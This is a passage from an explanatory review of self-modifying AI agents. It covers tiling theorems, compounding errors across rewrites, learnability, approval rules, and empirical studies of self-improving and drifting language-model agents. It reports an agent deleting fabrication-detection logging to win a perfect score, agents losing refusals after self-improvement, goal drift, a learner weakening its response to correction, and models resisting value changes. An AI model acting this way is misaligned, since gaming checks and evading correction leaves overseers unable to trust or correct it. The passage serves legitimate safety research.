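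Faith in the joint best choice is the hardest assumption for a limited agent to meet. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Suppose a chess program expects a particular reply to be worth 0.8. It might expect only 0.7 from leaving the choice until its turn comes, because it sometimes runs out of time or makes mistakes. It would then expect to gain 0.1 by rewriting itself to make that reply. Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle, because the agent must know how good its later action will be, even though it does not have to predict the action itself.

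A limited agent will also have trouble being certain of its own decision procedure, since its code may contain faults. Even if the code has none, the theorem requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed a framework in 2013 that handles such self-reference without contradiction, but no real computer could do its calculations.

Demski and colleagues think they could relax the limit on rewrites considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. A permanent rewrite has consequences that go on forever, so the agent can never observe all of them.

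Even if all five assumptions hold, the theorem does not show that an agent can trust a more capable successor, because the later self it trusts uses the same prior and the same decision rule. The agent already expects its own later choices to be as good as those of any successor it could install. A slow chess program, by contrast, would benefit from a successor that can find moves it would have missed. The theorem gives the agent a reason to stay as it is, but no way to tell an improvement from a harmful change.

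### Combining the two approaches

Demski and colleagues hope to replace the unrealistic assumptions by building an updateless agent on logical induction. One problem is that the agent's prior would come from the logical inductor's early probabilities, which can be almost anything because the inductor has done little computation by then. An agent that always followed the policy it would have chosen at the start would be acting on nearly arbitrary beliefs.

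As a remedy, they propose that the agent act as if it had updated on what it has learned, unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a version of the counterfactual mugging in which the predictor asks for $10 and the prize is $100. The coin may be biased, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay if the probability of the side on which it has to pay is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. An ordinary updateless agent gets both cases right, but it is not yet clear how to make an updateless agent built on logical induction do the same with what it learns by thinking.

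It is also unclear what should count as an observation. When an agent learns by thinking, its beliefs change although it has seen nothing new, so Demski and colleagues treat its entire set of beliefs as the observation. But at any time, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only a finite number of statements. A statement listing all these probabilities would be far longer than any of those statements, so the inductor would have no probability for it. The agent therefore could not weigh the different sets of beliefs it might come to have, which it must do to choose updatelessly.

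In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has modified logical induction so that it also gives coherent probabilities to these longer statements. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about what would happen if it responded to such an observation in a particular way. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions that might provide these beliefs. For example, an agent that believes a general rule should also believe each instance of it, even when the statement of that instance is very long. They conjecture that some version of these conditions would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

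## Errors over many rewrites, in theory and in present systems

Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues shows that an agent that always finds the best policy loses nothing, by its own standard, when it rewrites itself. But real agents make small mistakes, and a mistake in a rewrite can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use the same model to calculate how much worse such mistakes can make an agent perform.

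### Four small errors

Tětek and colleagues consider four ways an agent may be imperfect. It may make slightly suboptimal choices, so that its policy is worth up to ε less than the best one. Its utility function may be off by up to ε at each step. Its beliefs may be slightly wrong, so that its probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to ε. Or its discount factor may be too low, so that it cares too little about the future.

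Only suboptimal choices can become more costly as time passes. At step t, the agent can expect to lose at most

the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1−γ)

of the utility still available from that step onward. A wrong utility function costs at most 2ε/(1−γ) at any step. If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, the most an agent can get from any step onward is 100, and the worst cases are as follows:

| Step | Loss from suboptimal choices | Loss from a wrong utility function |
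|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 101 | 0.027 | 2 |
| 501 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 701 | 11.4 | 2 |
| 918 and later | 100 | 2 |

The loss grows because the agent discounts future losses. At the first step, losing everything from step 918 onward counts as a loss of 100 × 0.99⁹¹⁷, just under 0.01. An agent whose choices can be off by 0.01 may therefore start a line of successors that work perfectly for 917 steps and never achieve anything again. An agent that could not rewrite itself, and stayed within 0.01 of the best at every step, would still lose at most 0.01 at step 918.

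An agent may also overlook an early failure in its successor if that failure is unlikely. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.0001 to some observation at the first step, and its successor would do nothing useful after that observation. The successor would lose 99 if the observation occurred, but the agent's expected loss is only 0.0099.

Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case loss reaches its maximum of 10 near step 67. Someone who cares that much less about later steps has no reason to object, since the loss as judged from the start never exceeds ε. It is a danger when designers care about the distant future and use a discount factor only to make the calculation manageable.

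A wrong utility function does not have this effect, because an agent that optimises perfectly keeps pursuing the same slightly wrong goal. Suppose one action is really worth 1 a step and another 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99. It may choose the worse action every time and lose 0.02 a step, which adds up to 2. The agent has no reason to adopt a worse function later or to correct the one it has. The error of 0.01 is in the value of a whole policy in one column of the table and in the value of a single step in the other. For about the first 500 steps, the wrong utility function can do more damage.

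The loss from wrong beliefs or wrong discounting does not grow with time either, but it can be large from the start. Suppose a machine produces 1 a step until it breaks. One setting never breaks it, and another breaks it with 2% probability at each step. An agent that believes both settings carry a 1% risk may choose the second. Its actual expected return is then about 33, when it could have had 100. For beliefs that are off by 0.01, Tětek and colleagues prove an upper limit of 99.5 on the loss.

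An agent that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when 0.99 is correct can do even worse than the owner of that machine. It prefers a reward of 1 per step for seven steps and nothing afterwards, which it values at 5.2, to nothing for seven steps and 1 per step forever after, which it values at 4.8. With the correct discount factor, the first option is worth 6.8 and the second is worth 93.2.

All these limits describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues also consider utility functions and beliefs with random errors in either direction. With the same numbers, they show that an agent can still lose an average of 0.5 from errors in its utility function and about 11 from errors in its beliefs. For suboptimal choices, they prove only the worst case and leave the typical case to future work.

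They also assume that nobody corrects the agent and that it makes no allowance for its own mistakes. An agent that knew it was fallible might be more reluctant to rewrite itself. But they point out that its reasoning about its own fallibility could contain the same errors.

### Keeping a goal but losing the ability to learn

A successor can store the right utility function and still pursue it badly. Wang and colleagues study one way this can happen, in which a learner accepts rewrites that improve its results on the evidence it has but weaken its ability to learn from new evidence. Whichever of its five parts the learner changes, the effect on learning depends on how the change affects the set of models it could end up using.

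The VC dimension of a set of models measures its flexibility, or capacity. It is the largest number of examples for which the set contains a model to fit every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a learner sorts points on a line into two classes, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each point. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can fit any answers for two points but not alternating answers for three. In general, polynomials of degree d can fit any answers for d + 1 points. With polynomials of degree 99, the learner could match 100 coin tosses perfectly, but this would not help it predict the next one.

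Raising the degree never makes the best fit to the existing data worse, because the larger set still contains all the old polynomials. A learner that judges rewrites by this fit may therefore keep raising the degree. Switching to a faster search method, however, doesn't change the set of polynomials.

Wang and colleagues call a set of models learnable if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever the source of the data. They prove that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the set of all models the learner could reach has limited capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A set containing a single model has zero capacity, but a learner that could move through infinitely many such sets might be able to fit any data.

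An ore robot could cross this boundary without changing its goal. It might keep adding adjustable parts to its geological model until the model matched every past survey but predicted new ones no better than chance. The robot would still prefer finding ore to not finding it, and would still choose the site its model favoured.

A realistic agent would refuse such a rewrite if it could foresee the result. The agent in this model is short-sighted: it accepts any edit it can prove will immediately raise its utility on the evidence it has. A more far-sighted agent would need to know how well its successor will do on data neither has seen. The proof that an agent will destroy its own ability to learn also assumes that its utility function directly rewards capacity, which few designers would intend.

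A system that crosses the boundary loses a guarantee but does not necessarily fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often predict well even when their capacity is too great for the usual guarantees, but argue that there is no general reason to expect this to continue in a system that keeps enlarging its own set of models. Their proofs also assume that the data come from a source that never changes, whereas an agent's actions often change what it observes.

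### A rule for accepting rewrites

To keep a learner within the boundary, Wang and colleagues propose a "two-gate" rule. The learner accepts an edit only if it clearly reduces error on separate validation data and the new models belong to a set whose capacity is below a cap. Before looking at the validation data, designers choose the set and the cap based on the number of training examples.

For example, suppose errors measured on the validation data are within 0.02 of the true errors, and designers want every edit to reduce the true error by at least 0.01. The measured error must then fall by at least 2 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.05. If it falls from 0.30 to 0.25, the true error was at least 0.28 before and is at most 0.27 now. The rule also limits how often the learner can change. If the true error starts at 0.30 and no model in the permitted set can get below 0.10, the learner can make at most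 20 edits.

The guarantee holds only while the rule stays in force. A learner that can edit its approval filter may have a reason to weaken it, since the filter blocks edits that would raise the learner's immediate utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the filter unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the filter to preserve the cap. They do not claim to have solved the problem of how to check the filter itself.

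Losing the ability to learn can also make an agent impossible to correct. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* describes a learner that responds both to rewards for its task and to corrections from people. It gradually rewrites its update rule so that the same amount of correction changes it less and less, while it stays good at its task and may pass every test of its present behaviour. Unlike the realistic chess program, which would resist correction to keep its goal, this learner might not resist at all, but correcting it would still have little effect.

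### What present systems rewrite

Most current self-improving systems are agents built around a language model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides what these agents change into the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the scaffold around it (prompts, memory, tools and the logic that controls them). Scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to reverse, while weight changes can improve the agent on many tasks at once.

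| System | What changes | What decides whether a change stays |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including its tools and workflow | Scores on programming tasks |
| Absolute Zero | The model's weights | A fixed training method that checks answers by running code |
| SE-Agent | A store of strategies from past tasks | The agent's own summaries of its attempts |
| AFlow | The order in which the system calls the model and combines its answers | Scores on programming tasks |
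| MOSS | The source code of an agent in everyday use | Tests on earlier failures, then the user's approval |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest of these to the self-modifying learners of the theory. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues use tests where Schmidhuber's original design required proofs. The agents cannot edit the fixed rules for maintaining the archive of agents and choosing which of them will produce the next version.

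An online lesson, *Darwin Godel Machine*, reports that the system of that name raised its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. The system also learned to cheat on a test of whether its agents were making things up. One agent, Node 114, got a perfect score, but according to Mindplex's *The AI That Rewrites Its Own Soul*, it had deleted the logging code that the researchers used to detect fabrication.

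This resembles Omohundro's chess robot, which could increase its count of wins without playing. But Node 114 need not have had a high score as a final goal, because the system favours edits that score well whatever led the agent to make them. The case also illustrates the difficulty Wang and colleagues raise about approval filters, since one agent could edit the evidence that the score-comparison rule relied on, even though no agent could edit the rule itself.

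Some other systems can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves; *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names the Gödel Agent and Hyperagents as examples. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that unreliable feedback can steer such a system away from its intended goal, and that errors can build up from one version to the next. They also point out that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself.

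### When fixing failures causes new ones

These systems often look for edits by studying tasks they have failed, but an edit that fixes those failures may make the agent worse at tasks it used to do well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when the overall effect is sure to be positive for agents that rewrite their prompts, code and tools while the language model stays the same.

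Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks. An edit improves its results on those tasks enough to raise its average reward over all tasks by 0.03. On the other 80%, the edit changes its reward by an average of 0.05 per task, in unknown directions. If all these changes are for the worse, they lower the overall average by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the edit does more harm than good. If the changes average only 0.02, they lower it by at most 0.016, so the agent gains at least 0.014.

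Cai and colleagues turn this calculation into an approval rule that also allows for measurement error. With enough test data, the guaranteed gains from successive edits add up with high probability, even when later edits depend on earlier ones. This is the opposite of the decline that Tětek and colleagues describe, but it requires fresh evaluation after each edit the agent adopts.

The rule stops approving edits once the agent's remaining room for improvement is smaller than the possible losses the rule has to allow for. Measuring each edit's actual losses can let the agent improve further before this happens, but the tests require more resources as the gains become smaller. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a successful first edit leaves an agent that can never produce another acceptable edit.

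The theory takes the reward as given. If the reward leaves out something the designers care about, an edit can pass every check and still make the agent worse in that respect.

### Safety lost during self-improvement

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but the scores that self-improving agents use seldom measure whether the agents still refuse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared agents before and after they had improved themselves on ordinary tasks.

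In one experiment, SE-Agent worked on SWE-bench problems for three rounds and recorded strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful software, with and without these strategies in its prompt. In another, AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for a better way to organise calls to a language model, using harmless programming exercises. The researchers gave its original and final versions the same kind of harmful requests. They also tried simple remedies, telling SE-Agent to treat its memories only as references and telling AFlow's final version to consider safety when combining answers.

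| Agent and measure | Before | After | After with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent refuses | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent produces harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow refuses | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow produces harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's final version looked harmless. It generated three answers and used them to produce a final one. This usually helps with programming, and Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* gives choosing the best of three answers as an example of a useful workflow. But when asked for harmful software, AFlow tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one case it chose an answer with working code for communicating with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages to simulate an attack.

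It is less clear why SE-Agent changed. The strategies came from ordinary programming, and the model's weights stayed the same. Comparing results with and without the strategies cannot show whether their content reduced the refusals or whether any long text about programming would have.

Changing a model's weights had a similar effect. Absolute Zero trains a model on programming problems that the model generates itself. Shao and colleagues ran this training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps. The models gradually became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

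An agent that learns from memory can also change suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. Regular testing would have given little warning of the change.

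These agents became less safe without changing the measure they were improving on. That measure never included refusing harmful requests, so the process did nothing to preserve it. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes checking for such losses in every cycle of self-improvement, and gives the example of a system that becomes 10% better at writing code but 15% less truthful. Its safeguards still depend on designers knowing which properties to measure.

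Few of the changes that Shao and colleagues studied are strictly rewrites. SE-Agent added to its memory by a fixed procedure, Absolute Zero followed a fixed training method, and a separate search procedure redesigned AFlow's workflow. The results are still relevant to rewriting, because an agent that edits its own code by trial and error also keeps whatever changes score well on its tests.

### Drift without a rewrite

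A language-model agent can stop pursuing its assigned goal even if nobody changes its code or weights. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report* by having models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, gave each agent the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news and emails that favoured the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change.

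Arike and colleagues scored drift from 0 to 1. For example, an agent that put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure would score 0.2. When the goal was profit and the prompt simply stated it, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. When the goal was to reduce emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" considerably reduced drift.

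In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. The agents drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable stocks in 240 runs, and its only lapse was sometimes failing to sell a few it already held. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones.

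The agents may have drifted because the original instructions were by then too far back in the text. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies the text contained, the worse the agents performed afterwards. This suggests that the agents were imitating their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

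*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave them the whole record of GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps and had them take over. Several of the newer models drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

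The effect depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. Most of the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suspect they recovered because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

Similarly, when a self-rewriting agent passes its records to its successor, the successor may copy its predecessor's mistakes from them, even if it is more capable and has the right instructions. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes feedback through shared memory as an implicit form of self-modification, because the agents keep changing the text that guides them. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that this kind of drift is hard to catch because each action looks plausible by itself. It proposes training a second agent to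 notice and correct the drift.

### Drifting and choosing

An agent that keeps its old goal in these experiments may be continuing the pattern in the record rather than protecting the goal. In another test, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps and then edited its system prompt to say that the goal was reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B went on pursuing profit. But the same model gave up an assigned profit goal when it took over from GPT-4o mini, so in both cases it did what the record showed.

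Omohundro's argument applies to an agent that compares itself with a possible successor, predicts what each would do and judges the results by its present goals. None of the drifting agents made this comparison. Nobody offered the fund managers a new goal to accept or refuse. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents do propose their own successors, but the system keeps or discards them based on their scores on programming tasks. Whether an agent drifts therefore doesn't show whether it would accept a new goal if someone offered it one, just as drinking whisky doesn't show that an agent wants to lose its way.

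To test this directly, researchers would give an agent a goal and the power to replace it, tell the agent what the replacement would do, and vary the reward for accepting. A realistic agent should refuse any reward too small to outweigh the loss as judged by its present goal, while an ignorant agent should accept even a tiny one. Researchers would also have to distinguish a preference for keeping the goal from obedience to the instruction that set it.

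Goals from training may suit such a test better than goals from a prompt. Arike and colleagues studied only prompted goals, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values, although no prompt had told them to.
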